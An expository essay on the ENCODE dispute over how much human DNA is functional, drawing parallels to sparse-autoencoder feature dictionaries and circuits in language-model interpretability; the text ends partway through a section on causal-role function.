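# The ENCODE dispute over functional DNA and what it implies for features and circuits found at scale in neural networks

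## What ENCODE catalogued and what a feature dictionary catalogues

ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, is a public research project that began in 2003 to list every functional part of the human genome. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) reported that the project could assign "biochemical functions" to 80 per cent of the genome. Evolutionary biologists objected that the consortium had measured activity and called it function. A stretch of DNA can take part in a cell's chemistry without the organism needing it to.

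Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, now publish catalogues too. These list "features", sometimes millions of them, extracted from language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The biologists' objection also applies here, because a feature can be active and have a sensible name without the model using it for anything.

### Genes and the rest of the genome

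DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases. The human genome, one full set of human DNA, has about three billion of them. To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene into RNA, a related molecule, in a step called transcription. It then cuts out the parts of the RNA it does not need and uses the rest to build the protein. The ENCODE Project Consortium counted 20,687 protein-coding genes. Measured from start signal to stop signal, these genes span about a third of the genome, but only 1.22 per cent of the genome's bases code for protein.

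Some of the remaining DNA clearly matters, because it controls when cells read the genes. Proteins called transcription factors bind to particular short sequences and turn gene transcription up or down. They bind at promoters, where a gene's transcription starts, and at enhancers, which can be far from the gene. Transcription also depends on how the DNA is packaged. DNA winds around proteins called histones, and biologists call the whole package chromatin. Where chromatin is open, other proteins can reach the DNA. Cells also attach small chemical groups to the histones, and these histone marks tend to correlate with the state of the surrounding DNA. One common mark sits mainly at promoters, and another accompanies DNA that the cell keeps permanently shut down.

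Comparing the human genome with those of other mammals can reveal which sequences an organism depends on, because those sequences change slowly. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but carriers of harmful ones leave fewer descendants, so those mutations tend to disappear. This process is called purifying selection. The consortium cited estimates that 3 to 8 per cent of bases are under purifying selection, along with other analyses that gave much higher figures.

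Junk DNA is DNA whose sequence does nothing that would lead natural selection to preserve it. Francis Crick suspected that most of the genome was "little better than junk", according to Scientific American's *Hidden Treasures in Junk DNA*. When the Human Genome Project presented its first draft in 2000, perhaps 97 per cent of the sequence had no apparent function. That is a much weaker claim than calling it junk, because it describes what biologists knew at the time. Non-coding DNA isn't necessarily junk either, since promoters and enhancers are mostly non-coding and cells cannot do without them.

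### ENCODE up to 2012

The US National Human Genome Research Institute launched ENCODE in September 2003 to follow the Human Genome Project, which had sequenced the genome but not explained what most of it did. A pilot phase ran until 2007 and covered 1 per cent of the genome, about 30 million bases. The organisers chose half of this by hand, favouring well-studied genes, and drew the other half at random from regions of differing gene density and conservation.

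The pilot groups found biochemical evidence of function for 60 per cent of the bases conserved across mammals. They also found many candidate elements with no sign of conservation. Their 2007 report raised the possibility of a large pool of neutral elements that are biochemically active but give the organism no specific benefit. So the consortium had already published a version of the objection that critics later made to its 2012 results.

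In 2007 the project expanded to the whole genome, and it eventually involved some 440 scientists in 32 laboratories. In September 2012 they published 30 papers at once, the main one covering 1,640 datasets from 147 cell types. In ChIP-seq, a typical assay, researchers fix proteins to the DNA they are touching, break the DNA into pieces, pull out one chosen protein with an antibody, and sequence the DNA attached to it. Another assay uses an enzyme that cuts DNA most readily where the chromatin is open. Both assays produce a signal along the entire genome, and software marks the stretches where the signal stands out.

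The claims the consortium could make about those stretches depended on how it defined a functional element. It defined one "operationally", as a discrete segment of the genome that encodes a defined product, such as a protein, or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature", such as protein binding or a specific chromatin structure.

Because of the "or" in the definition, a segment can qualify by its signature alone, even if nobody has shown that the cell or the organism would fare differently without it. Requiring the signature to be reproducible screens out measurement noise, but useless sites can still qualify. A transcription factor may bind the same useless site in every dish of cells, which makes the signature perfectly reproducible.

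*A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)* (2011), which consortium members wrote for other scientists, has nearly the same definition, but describes the goal as a list of "candidate" functional elements and warns that current knowledge may not settle the ultimate role of any given one. It also gives reasons to expect that the 3 to 8 per cent figure is too low. For example, comparisons between species can miss elements that are very small, evolve rapidly or arose recently in one lineage. The 80 per cent figure, published seventeen months later, counts all DNA that takes part in at least one RNA- or chromatin-associated event in at least one cell type. Critics responded by distinguishing between, as *Rubbish DNA* (2016) puts it, what an element does (its causal role) and why it exists (its selected effect).

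### From neurons to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers at an internal layer for a given input are called its activations. Each slot in the list is called a neuron, at least in the layers that interpretability researchers first studied. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody decides what any slot will represent.

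Elhage and colleagues, quoted in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagine an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout. Real neurons often respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction (a particular combination of neurons) and letting the directions overlap a little. This can work if only a few concepts are relevant to any one piece of text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, partly because neurons can come to respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

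A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that researchers train to undo the supposed overlap. It takes an activation $h$, a list of $d$ numbers, and an encoder converts it into a much longer list $z$, most of whose entries should be zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,h + b_{\text{in}})$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{in}}$ are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation:

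$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\,z$$

Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the entries of $z$ fix how much of each direction goes into the rebuilt activation. (Many versions also add a constant.) Training adjusts both halves to minimise, on average over a large body of text,

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which penalizes every nonzero entry. Researchers usually hold each column at length 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns to match.

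In a toy example, a layer has two neurons and the model encodes three concepts in them as directions 120 degrees apart, with cooking at (1, 0), tennis at (−0.5, 0.87) and tax law at (−0.5, −0.87). Neither neuron represents a single concept. The first neuron's activation rises for cooking and falls for the other two, while the second's rises for tennis and falls for tax law.

Suppose a text is about tennis, with strength 2, so the activation is (−1, 1.73). Let the encoder's weights be the same three directions, with no constant added. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and gets −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, which leaves $z$ = (0, 2, 0), so only tennis is active, at strength 2. The decoder multiplies the tennis direction by 2 and recovers (−1, 1.73) exactly. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2, which comes entirely from the penalty.

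The code (1, 3, 1) rebuilds exactly the same activation as (0, 2, 0), because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts. It would describe the text as mostly tennis with some cooking and some tax law. Reconstruction alone gives no reason to prefer either code, but the penalty favors (0, 2, 0), since its penalty is 0.2 and the other code's is 0.5. The penalty also makes the tennis entry slightly too small, because a value of 1.95 gives a total loss of 0.1975, compared with 0.2 for the correct value of 2. Researchers call this effect shrinkage, and it is one reason for the newer SAE designs.

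The scheme also depends on concepts mostly appearing separately. If cooking and tennis are both present at strength 1, the same encoder detects both, but at half their true strength.

In the toy case, we know the correct directions because researchers chose them, but nobody knows them for a real language model. Neither term of the loss measures whether the rest of the model responds to a direction, so an SAE can score well just by reconstructing activations from a few features at a time.

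Here, "feature" means one entry of such a dictionary, a direction together with a rule for when it is active. This definition is deliberately minimal. Barez and colleagues use a stricter one, in which a feature is a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and is also "causally relevant to" it. An entry fresh from SAE training has not yet met the second condition, so *Methodological disaster zone*, published at Stanford, describes each column as acting as a "candidate feature direction". ENCODE's 2011 guide also used the word "candidate".

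A transcoder has nearly the same equations as an SAE, but it is trained to produce the output of a component of a layer from that component's input, through a sparse list $z$. Its entries are therefore meant to describe a step of computation, whereas an SAE's describe a state. A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. This is explicitly a claim about use, since a part that contributes nothing to the computation does not belong in the circuit.

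### The parallel, and where it breaks

ENCODE and feature-dictionary projects follow much the same routine. ENCODE's laboratories ran assays along the whole genome in many cell types, and interpretability researchers run an SAE over activations from a large body of text. Software marks the genome segments where the signal stands out, while the SAE's encoder marks the dictionary entries that are active. A segment with the right combination of histone marks is then labelled an "enhancer-like" region. A feature is labelled from the passages that activate it most strongly, often by a language model, which is known as automated interpretation. Neither routine requires removing a part to see whether anything goes wrong.

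A search of the literature found no one who explicitly compares ENCODE with interpretability, so the comparison has to be argued for here. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, comes closest. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she suggests that some of the tidy structures researchers find in trained networks may be leftovers, like the human tailbone, and others side effects of training, in the way that "junk DNA constitutes a majority of our genetic code". She repeated the point about leftovers in a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine. Her analogy takes it as settled that most of our DNA is junk, which the ENCODE announcement seemed to put in doubt.

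Comparisons with biology can also support optimism about understanding neural networks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that organisms must use limited energy and space efficiently, that networks also face constraints, such as a fixed number of parameters, and that studying networks should therefore uncover principles and recurring motifs. That may be right, but if most of the genome is junk, organisms are a poor example of using space efficiently.

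An important difference is that ENCODE's segments are pieces of DNA, which exists independently of the assay, even though the consortium could be wrong about what a segment does. A feature dictionary's entries are produced by a second trained model. The activations it is trained on are real, and each entry's direction exists in the trivial sense that every direction in a space does, but the language model may not use that direction as a unit.

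The contrast is not perfectly clean, since ENCODE's software also set the boundaries between elements, and the number of elements depended on the threshold it applied. But changing the threshold does not create new DNA. A stretch of DNA is part of the genome even if the cell never uses it, whereas a feature may be a part that the model never uses or may not be part of the model at all.

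## Activity maps of the genome and the figure of 80 per cent

ENCODE reached its figure of 80 per cent (80.4 per cent, or about 2.4 billion bases) by counting every base that at least one assay marked in at least one cell type, so adding another assay or cell type can only raise the figure or leave it unchanged.

### The assays

For RNA-seq, researchers extract RNA from a batch of cells, sequence it in fragments called reads, and find where each read matches the genome. A match is evidence that the cells transcribed that DNA. The ENCODE Project Consortium used ChIP-seq, the antibody method, on 119 DNA-binding proteins in 72 cell types, and mapped up to 12 histone marks and variants in 46 cell types. DNase-seq, the enzyme method for finding open chromatin, can also show where a protein sits on the DNA, because the protein shields the few bases it touches from the enzyme. This leaves a small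 gap in the pattern of cuts, called a footprint.

These and related methods made up 24 standard types of experiment, according to Nature's news feature on the project, Maher's *The Human Encyclopaedia* (2012). The 1,640 datasets covered 147 cell types unevenly. A few cell types that laboratories often use had been through most of the experiments, while many others had been through just one. The transcription factors tested were also a small sample of the roughly 1,800 that humans have.

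The assays also differ in how precisely they locate an event. ChIP-seq identified 636,336 binding regions covering 231 million bases, an average of about 363 bases each. A transcription factor typically recognises about ten bases, so most of the DNA in a binding region is only near the binding site, but every base in the region counts towards the total.

### What the 80.4 per cent consists of

The consortium's summary of its elements gives these shares of the genome:

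| What counts as an element | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Anything that any assay marked | 80.4% |
| RNA of any type | 62% |
| Regions rich in histone marks | 56.1% |
| Everything except RNA and broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| Open chromatin or a transcription-factor binding region | 19.4% |
| Open chromatin alone | 15.2% |
| Transcription-factor binding regions alone | 8.1% |
| A binding-site motif or a DNase footprint | 8.5% |

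The same DNA can count in more than one row, so the rows don't add up to the total. The figures for RNA and histone marks alone add up to 118 per cent.

Excluding RNA and broad histone marks (those that spread over long stretches of DNA) lowers the total from 80.4 to 44.2 per cent of the genome. The excluded 36.2 per cent, nearly half of the headline figure, had been counted only because a cell transcribed it or because it carried a broad mark.

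These two kinds of evidence are related. Transcription causes cells to add some broad histone marks, so transcribing a long gene can leave both RNA and a histone mark as evidence for the same DNA, including the introns, which the cell cuts out of the RNA. Ewan Birney, who coordinated the project's analysis, made a similar point in a blog post on the day of the announcement, *encode my own thoughts* (Birney, 2012). He explained that the exons (the parts that stay in the RNA) and introns of known genes already covered 60 per cent of the genome, three quarters of the headline figure, and that several of the assays were expected to mark everything that cells transcribe. He wrote that another 20 per cent on top of that was "not so surprising".

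Critics often quote a higher figure for transcription, 74.7 per cent, which also comes from ENCODE. *Transcriptional and Post-transcriptional Gene Regulation by Long Non-coding RNA* attributes it to RNA-seq of 15 human cell lines. The 62 per cent covers known exons, plus bases that appeared reproducibly, above a conservative threshold, in sequenced RNA more than 200 bases long. The 74.7 per cent covers all the DNA copied into primary transcripts, the full RNA copies from which cells have not yet cut anything out, so it also includes DNA between the sequenced fragments.

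No single figure gives the transcribed share of the genome, because the share depends on how little RNA one is willing to count. *Pervasive Transcription of the Human Genome* pooled 4.5 billion reads from 23 human tissues and counted a base as transcribed if at least one read covered it. That gave 78.9 per cent, or 85.2 per cent with other evidence such as the full structures of known genes. Coverage rose each time the researchers lowered the threshold, and they expected more sequencing to raise it further.

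### Why the total grows with the number of tests

The consortium ran most of its assays on a priority group of cell lines, called Tiers 1 and 2. Open-chromatin sites cover 1.0 per cent of the genome in an average cell type from this group, and 3.9 per cent when the sites from all the group's cell types are combined. The table's figure of 15.2 per cent, which is not the coverage in any one cell, is higher still, apparently because it combines sites from all 125 cell types tested with DNase-seq.

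Transcription shows the same effect more starkly. According to *The Human Transcriptome*, assembled transcripts rarely cover more than 5 per cent of the genome in any one normal tissue, while ENCODE's pilot phase estimated that up to 93 per cent is transcribed in at least one cell type. (Some of that gap comes from stricter rules about what counts as a transcript.)

A simple calculation shows how far a union can go with no function at all. Suppose a genome is completely inert, and each test marks any given base with probability $p$. If the tests are independent, the chance that a base escapes all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$, so the expected share of the genome marked at least once is

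$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each test wrongly marks a random 1 per cent of the genome ($p$ = 0.01), then $n$ = 100 independent tests together mark 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent of it. With 147 tests, one for each of ENCODE's cell types, the figure is 77 per cent.

Real assays are not independent, though. If open chromatin covered an independent 1 per cent of the genome in each of 125 cell types, the combined coverage would be about 72 per cent, but ENCODE found 15.2 per cent. The sites overlap because all these cells have essentially the same DNA and many of the same proteins, so a sequence that is open in one cell type is often open in another. However, Maher reports that about a third of the 2.9 million sites appeared in only one cell type, and only 3,700 appeared in all of them.

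So the calculation shows that a large union is weak evidence of function, since inert DNA can produce one too. It doesn't show that 63 of ENCODE's 80 percentage points are noise. Overlap between cell types doesn't establish function either, since proteins can bind the same useless site in every cell type that contains those proteins.

The consortium checked whether its lists were levelling off. Towards the end, each new cell type still added about 9,500 open-chromatin sites on average, and a fitted curve flattened out at roughly 4.1 million, about double the number the analysts thought they had found. This is decent evidence that DNase-seq was detecting a limited set of sites rather than producing random marks. But the plateau only limits how much DNA can be open, and some of those sites may still do nothing useful.

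The same arithmetic applies to the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. If a feature has a one-in-a-million chance of being active on each token, independently of the other tokens, the chance that it is active at least once in ten million tokens is better than 99.99 per cent. It is therefore easy to show that most of a dictionary is active *somewhere* in a large body of text.

### The statistical objections

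In 2013 Dan Graur, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Houston, and several colleagues published the best-known attack on ENCODE's claim. They objected to inferring function from activity and also criticised the statistics. Scientific American's *ENCODE, Apple Maps and function* quotes one of their statistical complaints, that the consortium had favoured sensitivity (the share of real elements that a method finds) over specificity (the share of everything else that it correctly excludes).

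Favouring sensitivity makes sense for a catalogue, because researchers can later test a doubtful entry but not a missing one. But adding up the entries can then overestimate how much of the genome is functional. Suppose 10 per cent of a genome is functional, and a method finds 95 per cent of that but also marks 10 per cent of the rest. It will mark 18.5 per cent of the genome, and almost half of what it marks will be wrong. The problem gets worse when a region counts as functional if any one of several tests marks it. A hundred independent tests, each with a specificity of 99 per cent, have a combined specificity of only 37 per cent when used this way.

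Birney had partly anticipated this complaint. He conceded that setting thresholds across so many assays was "a bit of a nightmare", but the project's statisticians had developed a conservative rule based on agreement between repeated experiments. Like the word "reproducible" in ENCODE's definition, that rule addresses experimental noise, whereas Graur was concerned about real events that make no difference to the organism. An assay can detect open chromatin almost perfectly and still have poor specificity for function.

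Graur and his colleagues also accused the consortium of emphasising statistical significance over the size of effects. A coin that lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time is very nearly fair, but after 100 million tosses the excess of heads would typically be 20 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. Genomic datasets are also big enough for tiny effects to be statistically significant. ENCODE found 3,307 pairs of proteins whose binding sites coincided more often than expected, at a significance level of 10⁻¹⁶. Its 117 proteins can form only 6,786 pairs, so almost half of them passed the test. Some of those proteins surely work together, but the test doesn't reliably identify which ones.

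Critics objected that ENCODE relied on cancer and stem-cell lines, which tend to transcribe DNA that other cells do not. The three top-priority lines were a leukaemia line, an embryonic stem-cell line and GM12878, which researchers made from blood cells using a virus that makes them multiply. The next tier included HeLa, a cervical-cancer line more than 50 years old with a badly rearranged genome.

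This objection has some force, but less than it first appears. The consortium's third tier included more than 100 cell types, some of which had not been altered to grow indefinitely, and its researchers told Maher they wanted to study more cells taken directly from people. The 78.9 per cent figure for transcription also came from samples of 23 tissues, so widespread transcription doesn't seem to be just an artefact of the cell lines, though it may still result from counting single reads.

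Graur's strongest statistical point was about how researchers later used the list. Bradley Bernstein, an ENCODE researcher at Harvard, told Science (2014) about a study of five families with an inherited anaemia. The mutations responsible lay in supposed junk DNA that ENCODE had highlighted, and that DNA boosts the activity of the gene *ALAS2*. Graur answered that if the list covers 80 per cent of the genome, 80 per cent of all functional elements will be on it by chance alone. He was right about the full list, but a match with one of the narrower classes would be stronger evidence, since a random base has only an 8.5 per cent chance of falling in a motif or footprint.

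Bernstein told Science that Graur's criticism was too over-the-top to deserve a response, and Birney didn't answer the magazine's requests for comment. A group of consortium members gave a more substantial reply in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (2014). They acknowledged that it was an open question whether active but unconserved DNA is truly functional, and examined how coverage and evolutionary conservation vary with signal strength. This improved on the single total, which counts a base with a barely detectable signal the same as one with a very strong one.

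### The announcement and the smaller figures

The main paper's abstract used the phrase "biochemical functions", while its body used the more careful wording that the DNA "participates in" biochemical events. In public, the project's leaders went further than either. Michael Pazin, a programme director at the institute that funded ENCODE, said in an official video, "Very little of our genomes are junk." Birney told National Geographic's *ENCODE* that as researchers studied more cell types, "It's likely that 80 percent will go to 100 percent." This was quite reasonable as a forecast about the combined activity across all cell types, but his further claim that the genome has no large chunks of redundant DNA doesn't follow from it.

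A reader's comment below Birney's follow-up post, *Response on ENCODE reaction* (Birney, 2012), collects some of the newspaper coverage. The New York Times reported that at least 80 per cent of the supposed junk was "active and needed". USA Today said that at least 80 per cent of the genome contained gene switches, although the switches counted by the consortium covered 8.5 per cent. The Independent said that scientists had "once and for all" swept away the notion of junk DNA.

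Birney's first post, which appeared on the same day as the papers, was much more cautious than the publicity. He accepted that some of the events ENCODE had measured were "biologically neutral", as the pilot groups had suggested in 2007. He also explained where a smaller figure, 20 per cent, came from. Motifs and footprints cover about 8 per cent of the genome, and adding exons makes 9. The project had sampled at most about half of the elements, by his estimate, so he doubled this to 18 per cent and rounded up to 20. (This has nothing to do with the 19.4 per cent in the table, which is a direct count of open chromatin and binding regions.)

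He had wanted to publish both numbers, with 80 per cent as the overall figure and 20 per cent as a "conservative floor". But he wrote that most readers wouldn't have the patience for an explanation of the gap, so the consortium chose one. It chose 80 because that figure included all of the experiments, and nobody wanted to leave out a sub-project. The figure also best conveyed a genome "alive with activity", and the larger number "brings home the impact of this work to a much wider audience". These reasons explain why the consortium publicised the figure, but they aren't evidence that 80 per cent of the genome is functional.

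Lead authors later also gave a figure of 40 per cent, which is close to the 44.2 per cent that remains without RNA and broad histone marks. The figures of 80, 40 and 20 per cent reflect different decisions about which kinds of activity to count, and the 20 per cent also reflects a guess about what the project had yet to find. They are not successive corrections of one estimate, as no new experiment came between them. Even the 20 per cent is a minimum only if protein binding is good evidence of function, because the consortium had altered very few of the binding sites to test their function.

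Scientists also disagreed about who was to blame for the misunderstanding. Birney wrote in his follow-up post that "we could have used different terminology" and that precise definitions are hard to convey through the press. Max Libbrecht (2012), in *On ENCODE's results regarding junk DNA*, blamed both poor presentation by the consortium and poor interpretation by the media. Larry Moran, a biochemist at the University of Toronto, called the idea that journalists had misread the papers revisionist history in *what did encode consortium say in 2012* (2014), a post on his blog Sandwalk. Moran has the better case, because although journalists did drop the word "biochemical", the project's own leaders had made the claim about junk on video and in interviews.

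Libbrecht, who had worked on ENCODE, thought very few of its members believed they had proved 80 per cent of the genome functional. He thought the project's results had little bearing on how much of our DNA is functional, and that studying evolutionary conservation was a much better way to find out. He wrote that ENCODE's real contribution was to help determine what the functional DNA does.

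## The dispute over the meaning of function

Even if ENCODE's assays had made no errors and every base in the 80 per cent had taken part in some biochemical event, biologists would still have disagreed about whether those bases were functional, because "function" has more than one meaning in biology.

### Selected effects and causal roles

Most people would say the heart's function is to pump blood. The heart also makes thumping sounds and adds about 300 grams to a person's weight, but few people would call either of those its function.

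On the selected-effect account, developed by the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it or still maintains it. The heart's function is to pump blood, because animals whose hearts pumped better left more descendants, which helps explain why animals have hearts today. Heart sounds are useful to doctors, but they are a by-product because selection didn't favour hearts for making them.

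Robert Cummins proposed the causal-role account in 1975. He thought that biologists attribute functions to explain how a system does something, whatever the history of its parts. On his account, a part's function is what it does that contributes to a chosen capacity of the system containing it. The heart's function is to pump if the chosen capacity is the body's ability to circulate blood, but it is to beat audibly if the capacity is the body's ability to make noises, a consequence Cummins noticed himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The ENCODE Project and the ENCODE Controversy* calls his account the more liberal one, since we can choose any capacity that interests us.

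*On the Immortality of Television Sets* (Graur, Zheng and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of the DNA sequence TATAAA. Natural selection has maintained the sequence near the start of a gene because a transcription factor binds to it and transcription begins. Elsewhere in the genome, a random mutation produces a nearly identical sequence. The transcription factor binds there too, but no transcription follows, and the organism is neither better nor worse off. Only the first sequence has a selected-effect function, although ChIP-seq could detect binding at both.

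Accidental matches like this should be common. If the four bases were equally frequent and in random order, any given six-base sequence would occur about once every 4,096 bases (4⁶), or some 730,000 times in a genome of three billion bases. Proteins can't reach many of these copies because the chromatin around them is closed, but they can reach others.

Graur and his colleagues said that the second sequence has a causal-role function, which is to bind the transcription factor. For Cummins, though, binding would be a causal role only if it contributed to some further capacity of the cell. *Junk or functional DNA?* (Germain, Ratti and Boem, 2014), a philosophical defence of ENCODE, objects that the critics oversimplified Cummins by leaving out this condition. The objection is correct, but the stricter reading is also harder for ENCODE to satisfy.

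### The inference from activity to function

The critics also accused the consortium of a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent:

1. If a stretch of DNA is functional, it has a biochemical signature, such as protein binding or transcription.
2. This stretch has a biochemical signature.
3. Therefore, this stretch is functional.

The first premise is roughly true, since the consortium chose its signatures because known genes and regulatory elements have them. The assays measure the second. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise leaves open how often useless DNA also has a signature. The accidental copy of TATAAA satisfies both premises and has no function in the selected-effect sense. Doolittle and Brunet, in *On causal roles and selected effects*, call the inference "simply bad logic". They consider it especially dangerous when applied to cells, which are noisy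 enough to produce accidental binding and background transcription.

Defining "functional" as "having a biochemical signature", as ENCODE's operational definition does, avoids the fallacy, but the conclusion then only repeats the second premise. The conclusion also can't refute the idea of junk DNA, since biologists who believed in junk never claimed that it was chemically inert. A commenter below Birney's follow-up post compared the consortium to a geographer who defines every hill over 100 metres as a mountain and so finds mountains across most of the world. The geographer's definition is precise, but we learn nothing new about the landscape by applying it.

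A more charitable reading is that ENCODE treated signatures as evidence of function. Let $F$ mean that a stretch is functional and $S$ that it has a signature. Then by Bayes' theorem

$$\frac{P(F \mid S)}{P(\neg F \mid S)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)} \times \frac{P(S \mid F)}{P(S \mid \neg F)}$$

The last fraction measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose again that a genome is 10 per cent functional and a method finds 95 per cent of the functional part. If half of the useless DNA also has a signature, finding a signature raises the probability of function only to about 17 per cent. If 1 per cent of the useless DNA has one, it rises to 91 per cent. Studying known genes and enhancers gives an estimate of the top of the fraction, but not the bottom.

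Manolis Kellis and other ENCODE members acknowledge in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* that biochemical signatures alone are not definitive proof of function, and that a signature is often a consequence of function rather than a cause. For example, certain enhancers need the transcription factor GATA1 to work in developing red blood cells, but GATA1 also binds many other sites where researchers have found no enhancer activity or other evidence of function.

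### Doolittle's argument from larger genomes

W. Ford Doolittle, a biochemist at Dalhousie University, approached the issue by comparing genomes across species. Biologists have known for decades that genome size has little to do with an organism's apparent complexity, a puzzle called the C-value paradox. The lungfish has about 40 times as much DNA as a human and 300 times as much as the pufferfish *Takifugu*.

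In *Is junk DNA bunk?*, Doolittle (2013) asked what would happen if someone repeated ENCODE on species with much larger genomes, such as the lungfish. If the number of "functional elements" stayed about the same, most of the lungfish's DNA would be junk, or at most have a structural role, and it would be a suspicious coincidence if humans were nearly alone in having no excess. If the number grew with the genome, this would suggest that ENCODE's method counts junk as functional, since it is hard to believe that a lungfish is 40 times as complex as a human. Doolittle thought the second outcome more likely.

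The biologist T. Ryan Gregory posed a similar challenge, which he called the onion test. He asked why an onion needs a genome five times the size of ours.

Germain and colleagues reply that both arguments rest on a confusion between what an organism uses and what an efficient designer would need. They compare the onion to an overstaffed public company. A more efficient company might do the same work with half the employees, but it doesn't follow that half of the current employees do nothing, and dismissing them could cripple the company. The onion may likewise depend on DNA that a better-designed onion could do without.

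Doolittle made much the same comparison in an interview with Gitschier (2015), *The Philosophical Approach*, where he called the spliceosome, the machinery that cuts introns out of RNA, a case of "cellular bureaucracy". In his account, some proteins happened to bind the machinery and then compensated for later damage to it, so the cell could no longer do without them. The machinery came to include hundreds of proteins, and selection need never have favoured the added complexity. So Doolittle would presumably accept that a part can be indispensable in a badly organised system.

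The reply shows that the thought experiment doesn't prove that most DNA is junk. I would still count genome size as substantial evidence, because even closely related species can have vastly different amounts of DNA. If the extra DNA were in use, one species would have come to depend on a huge amount of DNA that its relatives manage without. An organism can come to depend on a protein complex in this way, but nobody has shown that this happens with most of a genome. *The extent of functionality in the human genome* (Mattick and Dinger, 2013) offers another explanation, that some large genomes contain extra copies of the whole chromosome set. This would account for some of the excess DNA, but it doesn't suggest that the organism needs the extra copies.

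### Junk and garbage

The biologist Sydney Brenner pointed out in 1998 that in everyday English, junk is the rubbish we keep and garbage is the rubbish we throw away. He thought excess DNA was junk because it was useless but harmless.

*An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (Graur, Zheng and Azevedo, 2015) turned this into a more formal scheme. It divides functional DNA into literal DNA, where selection preserves the order of the bases, and indifferent DNA, where selection preserves only the presence of the sequence. A protein-coding sequence is literal because, for example, only three of the 64 possible three-base sequences encode the amino acid isoleucine. A spacer that keeps two elements the right distance apart is indifferent. Junk DNA neither helps nor harms the organism. Garbage DNA is harmful but persists for a while because selection acts slowly and doesn't always remove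 it.

Cells can transcribe DNA of all four kinds, so detecting RNA doesn't show which kind a sequence is. Activity may even be a sign of harm. A short sequence repeated too many times causes Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. A pathologist could describe the repeats' causal role in the disease, but it would be odd to conclude that their function is to cause it.

The scheme also classifies DNA by what it does now. Junk DNA can mutate into something useful, and a few *Alu* elements, a common kind of repeated sequence, have done so, but this doesn't make the other *Alu* elements functional.

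The critics don't all define junk the same way, so two biologists could agree on every fact about a spacer and still disagree about whether it is junk. Graur's scheme counts a spacer as functional, but Doolittle reports that most advocates of junk DNA would still call it junk as far as information is concerned, because its sequence doesn't matter.

Doolittle also specifies that he means selection at the level of organisms. Without this restriction, the selected-effect account could classify a good deal of parasitic DNA as functional. At least 44 per cent of the human genome consists of transposable elements or their remains. These elements are sequences that can copy themselves to new places in the genome, and one that does so efficiently can spread even if the organism gains nothing. Its ability to copy itself is arguably a selected effect, but one that benefits the element rather than the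 organism.

### The medical case for ENCODE's approach

Germain, Ratti and Boem worked at a cancer institute in Milan, and their defence of ENCODE is mainly about medicine. They begin by arguing that selected effects presuppose causal roles. Before biologists can say that selection favoured hearts for pumping, they have to know what pumping contributed to an animal's survival, which is a causal role. The selected-effect account therefore adds to Cummins's account the requirement that the capacity in question be survival and reproduction.

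Doctors often care about other capacities. As the paper says, making people healthier "most often has very little to do with granting them more offspring". A genetic variant might make a drug dangerous or cause disease in old age, with almost no effect on how many children people have. Selection also can't have been acting strongly against a common variant, or it would have become rare. Studies of evolutionary conservation could therefore miss much of the DNA that explains why patients differ.

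Germain and colleagues describe ENCODE as the first step of a two-step method. Researchers record what each part does, and later investigate whether that activity contributes to something they want to explain. For example, the protein made from the gene *SF3B1* binds RNA and several other proteins. Those activities suggested a causal role, and evidence now indicates that the protein helps remove introns. Researchers have also linked mutations in the gene to faulty splicing in cancer.

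Graur and colleagues objected in 2013 that ENCODE's choice of which biochemical activities to count was arbitrary. Cells copy all of their DNA before they divide, so by the same reasoning 100 per cent of the genome has a reproducible biochemical signature. Germain and colleagues reply that biologists know of countless cases in which transcribing a particular stretch of DNA, or binding a protein to it, makes a difference, but hardly any in which merely copying it does.

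Graur's group also calculated that ENCODE had narrowed the search for function only from 3.5 billion bases to 2.7 billion. But ENCODE also records which activity occurs at each place, so researchers can use it to form specific hypotheses even where it doesn't narrow the search. An enhancer-like signature, for example, gives them a reason to test whether the DNA affects nearby genes. I think this is a convincing defence of the catalogue. It doesn't require 80 per cent of the genome to be functional, because a list of hypotheses can be valuable even if most of them turn out to be wrong.

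### The missing capacity

On Cummins's account, a claim about a part's function is incomplete unless it names the capacity the part contributes to. *Estimating the prevalence of functional exonic splice regulatory information* provides an example. Some short sequences within exons promote the inclusion of their exon in the finished RNA. Such a sequence has a causal-role function if, by doing this, it contributes to the cell's capacity to splice correctly. Researchers can test this by mutating the sequence and checking whether splicing goes wrong.

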